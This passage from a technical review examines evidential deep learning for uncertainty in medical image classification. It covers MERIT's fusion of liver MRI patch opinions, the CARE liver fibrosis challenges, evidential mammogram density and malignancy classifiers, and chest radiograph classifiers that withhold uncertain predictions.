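Suppose one view has 8 units of evidence for cirrhosis and none against, and another has the reverse. Each view then has a belief of 0.8 in its own class and u = 0.2. Cumulative fusion gives evidence of (8, 8). Adding the usual one per class makes the total 18, so each class has a belief of 8/18 = 0.44, and u = 2/18 = 0.11. Dempster's rule gives the same values. The conflicting mass is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so C = 0.36. Each belief is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.44, and u = 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11.

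| Two views, each with belief 0.8 and u = 0.2 | Rule | Belief in cirrhosis | Belief in no cirrhosis | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict each other | Either rule | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Both support cirrhosis | Cumulative fusion | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Both support cirrhosis | Belief constraint fusion | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |

The contradiction has nearly halved u, whereas most people would be less sure of a diagnosis after two confident readers gave opposite answers. As with scan C in the previous section, the disagreement shows only in the class probabilities, which are 0.5 each.

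This also happens in less extreme cases. The supplement to the MERIT paper gives an example with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.5 in one view, 0.4 and 0.2 in the other, and u = 0.4 in both. Dempster's rule lowers u to 0.21 even though the views lean towards different classes.

The reason is clear when Dempster's rule is written in terms of evidence. With two classes, the combined evidence for a class is the sum of the two views' evidence plus half their product. Two views with 8 units each for the same class therefore give 8 + 8 + 32 = 48 units, three times their sum. Under both rules, adding a view never reduces the evidence for any class, so it can never raise u. A view with no evidence leaves the result unchanged, which is useful when a patch contains mostly background.

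In 2023 Gao and colleagues combined all ten views by Dempster's rule. MERIT first adds up the evidence from the nine patches, because each patch shows only part of the liver. It then uses Dempster's rule to combine the total with the whole-liver opinion, because both now cover the entire liver and the aim is an answer consistent with both.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the mixed scheme had the highest AUROC for cirrhosis, at 0.855, against 0.850 for cumulative fusion throughout and 0.843 for Dempster's rule throughout, but these gaps are smaller than the variation between test folds. Calibration differed more, with an ECE of 0.188 for Dempster's rule throughout and about 0.10 for the other two. This fits the inflated evidence in the worked example, although ECE does not measure whether a model is over- or under-confident. For significant fibrosis (stage S2 or worse), the mixed scheme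 had the best AUROC, at 0.874 against 0.857 and 0.858 for the other two, but the worst ECE, at 0.154 against 0.121 for cumulative fusion.

### Overlapping patches and contradictory views

Both rules treat the views as independent sources, but MERIT's patches are not independent because they overlap. Neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area. The central 32 by 32 pixels appear in all nine patches, and a point in the square appears in more than three on average. The whole-liver view also contains all of these points.

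Suppose nine patches all contain the same central nodule, and it leads each patch to produce 2 units of evidence for cirrhosis. Cumulative fusion adds these up to 18 units, which gives u = 0.10. If the patches only repeat the same information, 2 units and u = 0.50 would be fairer. Training offers some protection, because the loss on the combined opinion penalises confident mistakes and the network can learn to produce less evidence per patch. However, that adjustment reflects the overlap in typical training scans and may not suit an unusual one.

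Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, criticised evidential methods in which every added opinion lowers the uncertainty. In their example, two people watch coloured balls come out of a box, and one of them cannot tell red from green. If they disagree about a red ball, a listener who does not know which of them is colour-blind should not become more certain. Xu and colleagues average the evidence instead of adding it, a rule that subjective logic provides for dependent opinions. Two opinions with uncertainties u and u′ then have a combined uncertainty of 2uu′/(u + u′).

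Averaging removes the double counting, so nine patches with the same 2 units of evidence give 2 units. For the two contradictory views in the worked example, it gives beliefs of 0.4 each and u = 0.2. The disagreement no longer lowers u, but it doesn't raise it either, because the formula for u uses only the two views' uncertainties and not their beliefs. Xu and colleagues describe their rule as increasing uncertainty for conflicting data, but u increases only when the added view is more uncertain. Unlike the other rules, averaging also lets an empty background patch raise u, for example from 0.2 to 0.33.

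The "conflictive degree" in the same paper is a more direct signal. It multiplies the distance between the two views' probabilities by the confidence of both, giving 0.51 for the contradictory pair and zero for the agreeing pair. Xu and colleagues use it during training to make the views agree on ordinary examples. A hospital could also use a number like this to refer patients whose patches disagree.

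Xu and colleagues tested averaging on six non-medical datasets, including handwritten digits, birds and faces. On test sets where they had added noise or swapped in a view from the wrong class, their method classified 84.0% of the faces correctly, compared with 61.7% for an earlier evidential method that uses Dempster's rule. Some of that gain may come from the training for agreement between views rather than from replacing Dempster's rule with averaging.

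Other methods combine evidence in ways that fall between adding and averaging. *Dynamic Evidence Decoupling for Trusted Multi-view Learning* (2024) separates the evidence that all views share from the part on which they differ, and averages the differing part because it may add confusion as well as information. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) learns a discount for each view's evidence, so that an unreliable view counts for less. MERIT uses neither method, though either could apply to liver patches.

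### Correcting for unequal numbers of patients per stage

MERIT gives each class a starting amount that reflects its share of the training patients. For significant fibrosis, the starting amounts are 0.44 for S1 and 1.56 for S2 or worse, instead of 1 for each.

When the network produces no evidence for a scan, the unequal starting amounts give a digamma loss of about 2.7 if the patient has S1 and 0.33 if the patient has S2 or worse. With equal starting amounts, the loss would be 1.0 in both cases. Training therefore pushes hardest for evidence of S1, the rare class. The common class needs less evidence because its starting amount already favours it.

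To test the effect of a changed mix of stages, Liu and colleagues removed patients from the test set to produce class ratios from 2:8 to 8:2. They compared a network without base rates, one that used them only in training, and one that used them in training and reset them to the new mix for testing. For cirrhosis, where the training classes were nearly balanced, base rates in training made almost no difference, but resetting them for the test improved both AUROC and ECE, most clearly when the mix was very uneven. For significant fibrosis, base rates in training already helped, and accuracy on the rarer class rose by 22.7% in relative terms on an evenly mixed test set.

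Resetting the base rate to match a hospital's patients changes the predicted probability more when a scan provides little evidence. For example, a scan with 2 units of evidence for cirrhosis and 1 against has a cirrhosis probability of 0.62 when the base rate is 0.54, as in the training patients. At a hospital where 20% of patients have cirrhosis, the same evidence gives 0.48. If the scan had 20 units for and 10 against, the probability would fall only from 0.66 to 0.64.

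The correction thus matters mainly for scans with little evidence. But if the evidence reflects the training mix, as counts of past patients would, Bayes' rule requires the same proportional change in the odds for every patient, and the 0.66 should fall to about 0.29. Liu and colleagues intend the evidence not to depend on the training mix, but they did not test this separately. Their experiment also fixed the mix in advance, whereas a hospital would have to estimate it, so the reported gains are probably close to the best case.

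### Accuracy and calibration on 703 patients

The scans came from four machines, a 1.5 tesla and a 3 tesla model from both Philips and Siemens. Liu and colleagues used fourfold cross-validation, dividing the patients into four groups and testing on each group in turn after training on the other three. For the significant fibrosis task, they repeated S1 scans and dropped some S4 scans to even out the classes.

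Besides softmax, the comparison included variational inference and prior networks. Variational inference replaces each fixed weight in the network with a probability distribution and samples from it. Prior networks also output a Dirichlet distribution, but they learn it by contrasting ordinary images with out-of-distribution ones.

| Method | Cirrhosis: AUROC | Cirrhosis: ECE | Significant fibrosis: AUROC | Significant fibrosis: ECE |
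|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.757 | 0.238 | 0.762 | 0.261 |
| Ensemble | 0.758 | 0.200 | 0.748 | 0.169 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.762 | 0.265 | 0.758 | 0.263 |
| Variational inference | 0.753 | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0.077 |
| Prior network | 0.737 | 0.218 | 0.706 | 0.212 |
| 2023 method | 0.823 | 0.159 | 0.824 | 0.145 |
| MERIT | 0.855 | 0.100 | 0.874 | 0.154 |

MERIT separates the stages much better than the five rival methods, and its accuracy for cirrhosis is 80.4%, against 74.4% for softmax. It is better calibrated than softmax but clearly worse calibrated than variational inference in both tasks. Variational inference has a low ECE because its confidence is modest, but it is less accurate, at 69.1% for cirrhosis. MERIT would be the better choice for a hospital that wants to identify cirrhosis, and variational inference would be better for one that needs to rely on the stated probabilities.

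Liu and colleagues suggest that MERIT came second on calibration because it mainly estimates uncertainty when test images differ from training images, and this test had no such difference. Their experiment on unusual scans, described below, does not support that explanation, because variational inference had the lower ECE there too.

MERIT does lead in AUROC on these data, but little of that lead may be due to evidential learning. All the rival uncertainty methods received the patches stacked together as one input, which was one of the weaker ways to use them. In a separate comparison of ways to combine views, averaging the patches' softmax predictions reached an AUROC of 0.809 for cirrhosis, and CMC, which trains the network to give different views of the same liver similar features, reached 0.815. These methods close about half of the gap between softmax and MERIT without using evidence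 or opinions. Liu and colleagues did not report ECE for them or combine them with dropout or an ensemble, so the table does not show what evidential uncertainty adds to a good multi-view network. The table also omits temperature scaling, which improves calibration with very little computation. For the ensemble they cite Masksembles, a technique that imitates an ensemble within one network, so the comparison may not include a full deep ensemble.

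The 2023 study is a further reason for caution. On 342 patients from two Siemens scanners, Gao and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.890 for cirrhosis and an ECE of 0.154, the lowest in their comparison, against 0.229 for variational inference. Two years later, on the larger and more varied dataset, the same method's AUROC fell to 0.823, while the ECE of variational inference improved to 0.050. The ranking of methods on calibration evidently depends a good deal on the patients and on how carefully the researchers set up each competing method.

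### Scans with masses, artifacts or earlier surgery

For this test, Liu and colleagues trained on the 577 ordinary scans and used the 126 scans with too little usable liver as out-of-distribution images. A good uncertainty measure should be higher for these images. They measured uncertainty with u for MERIT and with the entropy of the averaged probabilities for the other methods, and flagged every scan with uncertainty above the median as out-of-distribution.

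MERIT scored 70.6% at telling unusual scans from ordinary ones, compared with 56.7% for prior networks, 51.8% for variational inference, 42.2% for Monte Carlo dropout and 35.3% for softmax. Liu and colleagues present this as a near doubling over softmax, but softmax did worse than random guessing, which would score about 50%. Softmax's predictions were generally less spread out on the unusual scans than on the ordinary ones.

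A median cut-off flags half the scans. If the test mixed the 126 unusual scans with the roughly 115 ordinary ones held back from training, as the split implies, an accuracy of 70.6% means MERIT correctly flagged about 70% of the unusual scans and wrongly flagged about 28% of the ordinary ones. Few hospitals would see as many unusual scans as ordinary ones. If 5% of scans were unusual and the cut-off stayed at the same value, only about one in nine flagged scans would be unusual. An AUROC would not depend on a cut-off, but Liu and colleagues report only accuracy for the detection task.

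They also staged cirrhosis on both groups of scans. MERIT's accuracy fell from 81.3% on ordinary scans to 70.1% on unusual ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.741. Its ECE rose from 0.120 to 0.166, so its confidence was less reliable on the scans for which a doctor would most want a reliable warning. The other methods did little better than chance on the unusual scans, with AUROCs between 0.559 and 0.597. Variational inference again had the lowest ECE, 0.133, but its accuracy was only 57.5%.

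### Whether low uncertainty points to the disease

Since each patch has its own uncertainty u, a doctor could see which parts of the liver contributed most to the diagnosis. In three S4 livers that Liu and colleagues show as typical, the patches with more visible signs of fibrosis had lower uncertainty, while the whole-liver view had high uncertainty even when there were many signs. In three S1 livers, the whole-liver view had lower uncertainty, presumably because the absence of signs is easier to judge from the whole liver.

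They then covered parts of the image with 30-by-30-pixel squares and recorded the change in u. On S4 livers, u rose steadily as they covered one, three, five and then seven areas where doctors had marked signs of fibrosis. It rose more slowly and erratically when they covered random areas, and hardly changed on S1 livers. This is the desired pattern, but each setting used only three scans, too few to show how often it holds.

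A doctor can also trace a wrong answer to a particular patch, and Liu and colleagues suggest correcting that patch's opinion and combining the opinions again. This cannot fix some errors. In several of the misclassified cases they examined, a clinician who read the same image made the same mistake and only later learned that surgery had changed the shape of the patient's liver. For another patient, the full three-dimensional scan showed a loss of liver volume that supported the diagnosis.

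### Unseen hospitals: the CARE challenges

MERIT's cross-validation mixed patients from all four scanners, so the network probably trained on images from every scanner it was later tested on. Hospitals that buy a classifier usually have a different scanner and different patients from those in the training data. The CARE challenges, competitions held alongside the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024 and 2025, test classifiers under these conditions by keeping one hospital out of the training data.

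*Liver Fibrosis Quantification and Analysis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 LiQA dataset of 440 patients from three Chinese hospitals. The winning method scored each type of MRI image separately and averaged the scores. Its AUROC for cirrhosis was 0.768 on the validation patients and 0.648 on the test set, where 40 of the 160 patients came from an unseen hospital. Its AUROC for significant fibrosis fell from 0.752 to 0.593.

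The 2025 challenge, LiFS, extended LiQA to 610 patients. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* compares nine entries on 120 test patients from familiar scanners and 70 from an unseen hospital. It also compares them with two radiologists, with three and eight years of experience, who read the same scans. The AUROCs for cirrhosis were as follows.

| | With contrast agent, familiar scanners | With contrast agent, unseen hospital | Without, familiar scanners | Without, unseen hospital |
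|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry in each column | 0.862 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.715 |
| Median entry | 0.783 | 0.611 | 0.798 | 0.587 |
| Radiologist, 8 years | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Radiologist, 3 years | 0.736 | 0.639 | 0.695 | 0.548 |

On familiar scanners, the best systems match the experienced radiologist, and the median system does better than the junior one. At the unseen hospital, the median system is only somewhat better than chance. The top-scoring system fell from 0.862 to 0.494 there, and another team's system did best. Part of the drop comes from a harder mix of fibrosis stages, which fits with the radiologists also doing worse there. The benchmark's organisers adjusted for that mix. Of the median loss of about 20 AUROC points, they attributed about 6 to the mix and 14 to everything else, including the scanner, the protocol and the patients. With only 70 patients, the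 individual figures are imprecise, and 14 of the 22 confidence intervals for cirrhosis at that hospital include chance performance.

Results for significant fibrosis are even harder to judge, because only five of the 70 patients had S1. *Multi-modal Liver Segmentation and Fibrosis Staging Using Real-world MRI Images* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with 32 hand-designed measures of the liver's shape and texture. At the unseen hospital its accuracy rose to 92.9% while its AUROC fell to 0.477. Labelling every patient "S2 or worse" would also give 92.9% accuracy. In *Semi-supervised Liver Segmentation and Patch-based Fibrosis Staging*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report strong generalisation for the University of Nottingham's entry. The benchmark results support this for images without contrast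 agent, where the entry's AUROC for cirrhosis fell from 0.772 to 0.695, but not for images with contrast agent, where it fell from 0.839 to 0.541.

Later work on the same data shows how much the testing method can affect the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DINO-Med*, used features from DINOv3, a large network trained on everyday photographs, and reported accuracies of 78.4% for significant fibrosis and 75.8% for cirrhosis. They split the 360 training patients at random, so the classifier was tested only on scanners it had seen in training. Of those patients, 73% had significant fibrosis (S2 or worse), so predicting it for everyone would be 73% accurate.

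In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (November 2026), Pritha, Wang and Hu held each of three scanners out of the training data in turn. They measured how often a model ranked two patients from the same scanner in the right order of severity, where 0.5 is chance. Their best planned model, a deep network, scored 0.750 when the training data included the test scanner and 0.646 when it did not.

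The audit also uncovered a bug that ordinary cross-validation had hidden. In 115 of 460 patients, faulty cropping had left no liver in the image region from which a second model, a random forest, took most of its measurements. Most of the affected patients on two scanners had cirrhosis, so the random forest could learn that an empty crop meant cirrhosis, but none of those on the third scanner did. Its AUROC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.726 when the training folds included that scanner and 0.171 when they did not. Nothing suggests that MERIT has such a bug, but its fourfold cross-validation, which pools all scanners, would be unlikely to reveal one.

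Pritha and colleagues found that cut-offs also transferred badly to new scanners. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, their deep network's accuracy for cirrhosis on three unseen scanners was 62%, 39% and 48%, the same as if it had called nobody cirrhotic. Tuning the cut-off on each new scanner's labels raised accuracy to 64%, 74% and 71%. A cut-off on u could have the same problem, since the amount of evidence a network produces may also change with the scanner.

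The LiFS organisers ran controlled experiments relevant to two of MERIT's design choices. Networks that read only one slice, as MERIT does, scored 0.11 lower in AUROC on average at the unseen hospital than networks that read the whole volume. Combining the different types of MRI image late in the network instead of at the input raised AUROC by 0.07, which loosely supports MERIT's practice of combining views at the end. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hepatobiliary phase, MERIT's only input, also varies a good deal between centres, and adding contrast images helped some entries at the unseen hospital but hurt others.

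None of the nine entries is described as evidential. The team from Northwest University in Xi'an used uncertainty to order the training cases for its network. Its AUROC for cirrhosis on contrast-enhanced MRI fell from 0.780 to 0.641, both close to the median. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* shares several authors with MERIT and cites it among earlier approaches, but MERIT did not compete. The official measures were accuracy and AUROC, so the challenge did not test whether any system's confidence or uncertainty remained trustworthy at a new hospital.

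## Mammograms: evidential classifiers of breast density and malignancy

Tardy, Scheffer and Mateus (2019) were among the first to use evidential uncertainty on mammograms, and they did it without evidential training. They took networks that already classified mammograms with softmax and worked out the evidence from the logits afterwards, setting e_k + 1 equal to exp(z_k). With K classes, that gives

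u = K / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A hospital could calculate this u for a classifier it already owns, without retraining it.

The drawback is that this u depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax training ignores. Two-class logits of 2 and 0 give u = 0.24, while 12 and 10 give 0.00001, although softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities. Logits of −8 and −10 give a u above 5,000, because evidence defined this way is negative whenever a logit is negative. Tardy and colleagues rescaled or capped the logits to avoid numerical problems with very large values, and they warned that the scale needs attention.

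Their second measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an image lies from the average training image, relative to how much the training images vary. The network's next-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, g, and the distance is

D = √((g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ))

Here μ is the average list over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those lists, which describes how much the numbers vary separately and together. If each image had only one number, D would be how many standard deviations that number is from the mean. Calculating μ and Σ requires the training images, which a hospital that buys a classifier may not have.

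The classifier makes no prediction if either u or D is above a cut-off. In a toy test, Tardy and colleagues gradually blended a breast image patch into a foreign one. The uncertainty u rose around the middle of the blend but did not flag the purely foreign patch, whereas D did. Using D, the classifier also easily rejected photographs of flowers.

### What rejection achieved on real mammograms

Tardy and colleagues ran three experiments on about 1,600 mammograms of their own and on INbreast, a public Portuguese dataset. They mostly report precision, the share of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct.

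The first experiment separated low-risk from high-risk mammograms using BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system. BI-RADS categories run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very probably cancer), with 0 for an incomplete examination and 6 for cancer already proven by biopsy. A network trained on DDSM, an American collection of scanned film mammograms, had a precision of 0.65 on INbreast's digital images. Further training on 80 INbreast images raised that to 0.88. Discarding the least certain 40% of the 305 test images, about 120, added only 5% to the first network's precision and 2% to the second's, so labelling 80 local images for further training improved precision much more.

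In the second experiment, a network trained on 1,232 mammograms from one manufacturer's machine sorted images into four breast density categories. On 370 new images from the same machine, keeping only the most certain 60% of predictions raised precision by 8%. On 370 INbreast images from a Siemens machine, precision stayed low despite the uncertainty checks. The checks therefore failed on images from an unfamiliar machine, where hospitals most need them.

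The third experiment classified small patches as dense or not dense. The network was trained on ordinary mammograms, and the unfamiliar patches came from two-dimensional images synthesised from three-dimensional breast scans. The first 30% of patches were rejected mainly because of D, and u mattered more after that. Across the experiments, AUROC rose by up to 10% when the classifier kept 60% of the images.

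These gains are probably optimistic, because Tardy and colleagues plotted the cut-offs that worked best on the test images. A hospital would have to fix its cut-offs beforehand, and Tardy and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

They also trained the same networks with Sensoy and colleagues' evidential loss and, separately, with Monte Carlo dropout. Neither was clearly better than their own method once the classifier could reject images. Ordinary softmax probability and entropy also gave results similar to those from u. Bernhardt and colleagues later found much the same on other medical images.

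### MV-DEFEAT: one opinion from several views

A standard mammogram examination has four images: a craniocaudal (CC) view of each breast from above and a mediolateral oblique (MLO) view of each from the side at an angle. Tardy and colleagues classified images one at a time, but a radiologist compares the views. *A Multi-View Deep Evidential Learning Approach for Mammogram Density Classification* (Gudhe, Mazen and colleagues, 2024) describes MV-DEFEAT, an evidential classifier that combines the evidence from several views.

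MV-DEFEAT draws on Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) describes the general scheme for such classifiers, which form one opinion per view and merge the opinions with Dempster's rule, as in the 2023 method for liver patches.

Suppose a network grades density from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense). The CC view gives 12 units of evidence for B and 4 for C, so its u is 0.2. The MLO view, perhaps badly positioned, gives only 1 unit, for C, so its u is 0.8.

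| | Probability of B | Probability of C | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC view alone | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| MLO view alone | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.43 | 0.33 | – |
| Dempster's rule | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

A simple average weights the weak and strong views equally, whereas with Dempster's rule the weak view changes the result only a little. The merged u is slightly lower than the CC view's, even though the MLO view leaned towards another category. The rule had the same weakness with liver patches.

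A woman's two breasts usually have similar density, so all four views can be merged to classify density. Cancer usually affects one breast, so only the CC and MLO views of the same breast should be merged to classify malignancy. Even then, a tumour may be visible in one view and hidden by dense tissue in the other. If the network produces strong evidence for "benign" from the view that hides the tumour, this can cancel correct evidence of malignancy from the other view. The network would have to learn to produce little evidence when a view merely fails to show a tumour.

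### The datasets and the reported gains

Gudhe and colleagues used four public datasets: VinDr-Mammo, DDSM, CMMD and one they call VTB. *TN-Mammo* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the first three. VinDr-Mammo has 5,000 four-view examinations (20,000 digital images) from Vietnam. DDSM has about 2,620 film examinations from the United States, and CMMD has 3,728 digital images of 1,775 patients in China.

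The labels also differ. DDSM and CMMD have biopsy or other pathology results, but VinDr-Mammo has only radiologists' readings. Those readings are a coarse measure of suspicion, since BI-RADS category 4 covers probabilities of cancer from 2% to 95%.

The reported score is an average of AUROCs, weighted toward the more common density categories. Each AUROC measures how well the classifier separates one category from all the others. Every improvement in the abstract is relative to MVDL, a multi-view deep learning model that Gudhe and colleagues describe as the state of the art. The abstract gives no AUROC for either system.

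MV-DEFEAT's 22.53% gain in AUROC over MVDL on DDSM is relative, so AUROC rose by less than 0.2253. If MVDL had scored 0.70, MV-DEFEAT would have scored 0.70 × 1.2253 = 0.86, a rise of 0.16. The actual scores are missing, but AUROC cannot exceed 1, so MVDL cannot have scored above 1/1.2253 = 0.82 on DDSM. If it did no worse than chance (0.5), the rise was between 0.11 and 0.18. The same arithmetic works for the other results.

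| Task and dataset | Relative gain | Highest possible AUROC for MVDL | Possible rise in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, VTB | 12.57% | 0.89 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Density, VinDr-Mammo | 14.51% | 0.87 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Density, CMMD | 19.9% | 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Density, DDSM | 22.53% | 0.82 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| BI-RADS, DDSM | 31.46% | 0.76 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Benign or malignant, VinDr-Mammo | 50.78% | 0.66 | 0.25 to 0.34 |

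The abstract is somewhat unclear about which tasks its last two percentages refer to. According to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where the research took place, the 50.78% is for distinguishing benign from malignant tumours on VinDr-Mammo, so the 31.46% would be for the BI-RADS task.

Even the smallest rise in the table would be respectable. But the largest percentage rise comes from the weakest comparison, where MVDL must have scored 0.66 or less, not far above chance. MVDL also looks weak on density. *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk*, a review, describes an earlier density classifier, built on the 2012 network AlexNet, that reached an AUROC of 0.94 on mammograms from 1,427 women. The comparison is rough because the patients were different and film images such as DDSM's may be harder to classify. Still, beating MVDL by a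 wide margin may not mean beating the best available density classifier.

### What the gains say about reliability

Because the scores are AUROCs, these results are evidence only that MV-DEFEAT ranks mammograms better than MVDL does. A hospital that wants to rely on the uncertainty would also need to know whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, whether mistakes are more common when u is high, and whether u rises on images from an unfamiliar machine. The abstract reports no results on these questions, although it concludes that the findings strengthen trust in the system.

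The University of Eastern Finland's *Doctoral defence of Naga Raju Gudhe, MSc, 9 May 2025* (2025) lists "uncertainty calibration scores" among the measures in Gudhe's thesis. The thesis also covers an evidential model for microscope slides, and the university's page gives no calibration score for MV-DEFEAT.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to evidential learning. MV-DEFEAT and MVDL may differ in their networks and training as well as in how they merge views. A fairer test would compare MV-DEFEAT with the same network trained with softmax and its predictions averaged across views. In the MERIT study, averaging softmax predictions closed about half of the gap for cirrhosis.

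The gains on all four datasets suggest that the advantage over MVDL isn't specific to one dataset. The press release also presents them as a sign that the system adapts to different patients, but neither it nor the abstract reports a test like those in the CARE challenges, on a dataset left out of training.

### Density labels on which radiologists disagree

Because radiologists often disagree about the middle density categories, B (scattered dense tissue) and C (mostly dense), Triqui and Kaid-Slimane (2026) built a classifier just for that distinction in *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*. Most women fall into one of these two categories, so this disagreement affects most of any screening dataset.

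The phenotyping review reports how well a density classifier, which Lehman and colleagues developed on mammograms from 39,272 women, agreed with radiologists. Its four-category kappa was 0.67 with 12 individual radiologists and 0.78 with the consensus of five radiologists on 500 examinations. The consensus readings were probably less noisy than individual ones. In routine practice, eight radiologists reviewed 10,763 examinations that the classifier had already assessed, and kappa was 0.85. This last figure may be high partly because the radiologists could simply accept the classifier's answer.

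Label errors also limit the score of even a perfect classifier. Suppose half of a group of women truly belong in B and half in C, and 15% of the recorded labels are wrong at random. A classifier that always found the true category would have an AUROC of only 0.85 against those labels. An AUROC close to 1 on a real density dataset would suggest that the network had learned the habits of the radiologists who labelled it. MVDL's density scores were therefore probably well below the ceilings in the table.

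More training data may not improve breast density classification much. *Machine Learning-Based Approaches for Breast Density Estimation from Mammograms*, a review, describes a study that trained a classifier on subsets ranging from 1% to 100% of a very large private dataset. Accuracy improved only marginally with more data. The classifier's first choice was often wrong, but the correct category was usually among its top two. These results would be expected if neighbouring categories overlapped and most of the uncertainty were aleatoric.

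The standard penalty on misleading evidence leads an evidential classifier to assign little evidence to such overlapping cases, as with the S3 and S4 livers that look identical. A high u could therefore indicate either an ordinary breast on the border between density categories B and C or an image unlike anything in the training set.

Referral is also more likely to resolve uncertainty about malignancy than about density. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious mass is malignant, but a second reader assessing a breast between density categories B and C might also choose either one.

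Datasets that recorded the disagreement could help researchers separate these cases. For the TN-Mammo dataset, two radiologists at a hospital in Vietnam independently graded 676 examinations, and the head of department helped settle their differences. The published file gives only one density category per examination. If it included both readings, researchers could check whether an evidential classifier is less certain about breasts the radiologists graded differently, and whether that uncertainty appears in u or in the class probabilities.

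### Finnish validation and newer classifiers

In the 2024 press release, Gudhe said the next step was to validate MV-DEFEAT further as a tool for breast cancer diagnosis in Finland. The university's account of the thesis defence, nine months later, describes mammograms from Kuopio University Hospital. It also describes 30,000 annotations, made with the help of two radiologists, on images from the hospital and from public datasets such as DDSM. The account presents MV-DEFEAT as ready to be built into screening programmes but gives no result for it on Finnish patients. Large Finnish test sets exist. The University of Oulu's *Medical image analysis and computing in breast cancer evaluation using mammography data* describes Antti Isosalo's evaluation of other classifiers on nearly 50,000 screening examinations from the Oulu area.

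Tardy and Mateus, two of the three researchers behind the 2019 study, published *Leveraging Multi-Task Learning to Cope With Poor and Missing Labels of Mammograms* in 2022. They train one network on several related tasks, so that a mammogram with a poor or missing label for one task can still be useful for another.

Some density software already gives radiologists a confidence rating without using evidential learning. AuntMinnie's *AI, radiologists match when it comes to classifying breast density* reports on a tool that researchers tested on 93,650 screening mammograms. The tool displays a density category and rates it as certain above 87.4% confidence, reasonably certain between 73.7% and 87.4%, and uncertain below that. An evidential classifier with four categories would need about 20 units of evidence, all for one category, to reach 87.4%.

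Also showing the uncertainty u could in principle help a radiologist tell borderline breasts from images the tool cannot read, unless training had raised u for both.

Evidential learning has also been used to outline tumours in breast images. *Evidential learning driven Breast Tumor Segmentation with Stage-divided Vision-Language Interaction* (2026) uses a Dirichlet distribution to measure uncertainty along the tumour's edge and trains the network to reduce it, with the aim of producing a sharper outline. A blurred edge may correctly describe an ambiguous tumour, so it should also be checked that the network's errors fall along with its uncertainty.

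Newer mammogram classifiers tend to combine the views inside the network, before either view has produced a prediction. Ghayouri Pirsoltan, Babakordi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Token-Based Dual-view Fusion and Adaptation of Large Vision Models for Breast Cancer*, started with MedSigLIP, a large model pretrained on medical images, and added small modules that pass information between the CC and MLO views at several depths. On VinDr-Mammo, their AUROC for BI-RADS categories was 0.809, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 50.4%. They trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and the classifier outputs no separate uncertainty estimate.

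Exchanging information between views early lets a network check whether a shadow in one view has a counterpart in the other. MV-DEFEAT can't do this if each view's evidence is fixed before merging, but it can show a radiologist which view gave an uncertain result. A network could combine the two approaches by exchanging information between the views first and then producing an opinion for each, but this would violate the assumption in Dempster's rule that the opinions come from independent sources.

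## Chest radiographs: withholding a prediction when uncertainty is high

*Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2019) sets a cut-off on the evidential uncertainty, u. The network gives its prediction when u is below the cut-off and outputs "Do not know for sure; process case manually" when u is above it. Most of the group worked at Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical scanners. Their longer journal paper, the source of the two-class formulas earlier in this report, repeats the chest experiments and adds ultrasound and brain MRI.

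The classifier was DenseNet-121, a standard image network, with one output for evidence that a finding is present and one for evidence that it is absent. It was trained on two public collections. ChestX-Ray8 has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. PLCO comes from an American cancer screening trial and has 185,421 images from 56,071 patients. Every image was shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, a sixteenth of the pixels in a ChestX-Ray8 original, which could hide small nodules.

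For testing, two radiologists reread 565 PLCO images, and the majority of their two readings and the original label became the test label. Four radiologists reread 689 ChestX-Ray8 images and settled each label by discussion. These labels are better than the training labels. However, the group picked the test images at random from collections that average more than three images per patient, and neither paper states that the group removed those patients' other images from the training set. If it did not, all the scores below are somewhat too high.

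### Accuracy at four levels of coverage

The main experiment used five findings from PLCO. The table gives the AUROC of an earlier classifier by largely the same researchers, which made a prediction for every case, and of the evidential network at four levels of coverage.

| Classifier and coverage | Granuloma (calcified nodule) | Fibrosis | Scarring | Bone lesion | Heart abnormality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
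| Earlier classifier, 100% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Evidential, 100% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Evidential, 90% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Evidential, 75% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Evidential, 50% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

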